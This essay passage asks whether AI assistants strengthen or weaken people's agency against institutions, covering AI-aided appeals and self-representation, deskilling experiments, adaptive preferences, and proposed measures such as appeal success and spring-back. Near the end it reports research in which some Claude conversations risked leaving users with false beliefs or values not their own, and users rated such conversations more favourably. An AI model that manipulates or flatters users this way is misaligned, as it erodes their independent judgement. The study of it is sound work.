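AI may also make people harder to push around. Many people accept a bad decision because they don't understand the letter explaining it, can't afford a lawyer or don't know that they can appeal. An AI assistant can explain the rule and draft a reply the same evening. In the earlier example, an appeal cost $10 and succeeded one time in ten, so it was worth making only if the rule cost the worker more than $100. Leaving cost $60 a week, so the worker would tolerate any rule that cost up to that much. If an assistant cut the cost of an appeal to $2, the worker would tolerate a rule only if it cost $20 a week or less.

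More people seem to be representing themselves in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. The increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends, though other things may also have changed in those years. The rise in filings doesn't show that more of these plaintiffs win, and Cohen-Sasson distinguishes filings that look legally correct from filings that are effective.

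Consumers also increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, according to research cited in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026). *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes patients using AI against insurers that use AI to deny care. If both sides automate, an insurer could respond to a surge in appeals by reading them less carefully, which would reduce the benefit to patients.

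People who use AI every day often feel more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, with video diaries and two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. Most reported gains of more than one kind:

- They finished practical tasks faster.
- They thought more clearly.
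- They understood their own feelings better.
- They handled relationships better.
- A smaller number coped better with institutions. One father in Singapore had felt lost when arranging autism support for his son, and learned enough from a chatbot to judge whether the clinicians were worth their fees.

People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains. One American woman with several jobs and little family support credited a chatbot with helping her leave a partner and get an abusive manager fired. People in such situations are the most likely to put up with bad terms elsewhere, so these gains would matter a great deal if they are real.

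But feeling capable differs from being able to change an institution, and few participants felt that AI gave them any power over the labour market or the government. Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so they missed anyone who had found chatbots useless, much like the couriers who quit before researchers could interview them. Google, which sells its own chatbot, paid for the study.

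The last part of the optimistic case is that AI could expose local tyrannies. A prejudiced caseworker or a bullying supervisor can mistreat people for years because nobody compares their decisions with anyone else's. Software that makes thousands of decisions leaves records that others can compare. Bommasani and colleagues could find racial disparities in particular jobs because one vendor held the results for 156 employers, and Binns and colleagues could calculate what Uber kept from drivers' fares. An AI could also read every decision a benefits agency makes and identify an office that refuses twice as many claims as its neighbours. This is a strong argument against the idea that human management was gentler. But both groups needed access to the data, and an institution that keeps its records secret could make the same mistake everywhere without anyone outside noticing.

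### Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

If people contest decisions with AI's help, it matters whether they can still judge for themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for answers to the first 12 problems, but lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had never had help solved 74% and skipped 11%.

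The gap was partly caused by a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment with 585 people tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap narrowed, with AI users solving 71% of problems and people without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Since participants chose how to use the AI, this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the harm.

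Other experiments did not find harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), another randomized study, people with an AI assistant did not do significantly worse later than people without one. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, which may explain why the study found no harm. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people playing a board game ended with more discs when an AI helped them (27 of 64, against 22 without help), but did not reliably play better without it. Any harm seems to depend on how much of the thinking people leave to the AI.

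Judging whether a claim is true may differ from doing arithmetic. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people spotted false information better while talking to an AI, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had a reason to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so its advice may be less harmful in ordinary use.

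Not every lost skill reduces a person's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It defines a conversation with an AI as disempowering if it leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values. By that standard, losing the ability to write a formal appeal is a small loss if an assistant can write it, but losing the ability to notice that a decision is wrong is serious, especially if the assistant belongs to the institution that made the decision.

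Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them work. Severe risk of each of these three kinds appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

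### Wanting what one is allowed

When people are asked whether they mind how an institution treats them, their answers may reflect what they have learned to expect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, without their choosing it. Experience can also change what people want, but Elster thought the two kinds of change could be told apart if the earlier options returned. People who had learned something would keep their new preference, while people who had only adjusted would tend to adjust again.

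The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to inequality. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who had long thought of her husband's violence as painful but something women had to put up with. Nussbaum argued that governments should ask what people are actually able to do and be, not only whether they are satisfied.

A courier may be satisfied because the job is good or because they have stopped imagining a better one, and a survey would record the same answer either way. The same doubt applies to the 80% approval of social credit in Kostka's Chinese survey. Ratings given on the spot may be even less reliable, since users gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as carrying at least a moderate risk of disempowerment.

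This argument can be taken too far. A critic who treats every contented person as a victim of adaptation can never be shown to be wrong, and will end up overruling the people they mean to defend. Nussbaum accepted that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child stops wishing to fly like a bird. People's satisfaction is evidence about whether they are free, but settling the question requires changing what they are allowed to do and seeing how they respond.

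### What an institution could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of society people still run, for example by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. An institution could also measure what a person can do when its software makes a decision about them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one refusal | Money, time and access lost in the next three months by people who refused once, compared with similar people who agreed | People may refuse because they are already in trouble |
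| Share of appeals upheld | Appeals that the person wins, divided by all appeals decided | Most people with a good case may never appeal |
| Cost of leaving | Money and time lost before a person has an equivalent job or service elsewhere | Those who leave are often those who can do so cheaply |
| Spring-back | Change in the same people's behaviour after the institution suspends a rule | People may expect the rule to return |

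The cost of a refusal should include its consequences at other institutions that see the record. In the benefits example, the claimant would pay $140, but the office would report only $50.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show by itself whether an office decides well. If claimants win 5% of appeals, the office may be deciding well, or its reviewers may be repeating the software's decisions. To find out, the office could slip decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' pile and count how many they catch. It could also have independent reviewers examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, which would uncover the kind of mistake the insurer in the earlier example would have learned from.

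Leaving a court or a compulsory school may be impossible. The other three measures then matter more, because people can't escape a bad rule by going elsewhere.

An institution whose figures would look bad has little reason to collect them. Outsiders who collect them bear the cost while everyone benefits, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Governments could require the figures, as US regulators now require insurers to disclose data on denials. Bloomberg could not have done its analysis without that rule.

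Spring-back takes the most effort to measure. Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to attend every job interview its software picks, and 95% of them do. The office could suspend the penalty for missing one for six months in a random half of its branches, and clearly tell claimants there. If attendance fell to 60% in those branches and stayed at 95% in the others, the penalty would account for 35 points of the compliance. If attendance stayed at 95% everywhere, claimants might find the interviews useful, or might have lost the habit of refusing.

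The office could tell these apart by looking at which interviews people skip. Some interviews will be pointless, such as one for a driving job that is two hours away when the claimant has no licence. Claimants who use their own judgement will skip those and go to the useful ones. Claimants who still go to the pointless ones months after the penalty for refusing has ended may have become pliable, but the office should first ask whether they believed the penalty had ended.
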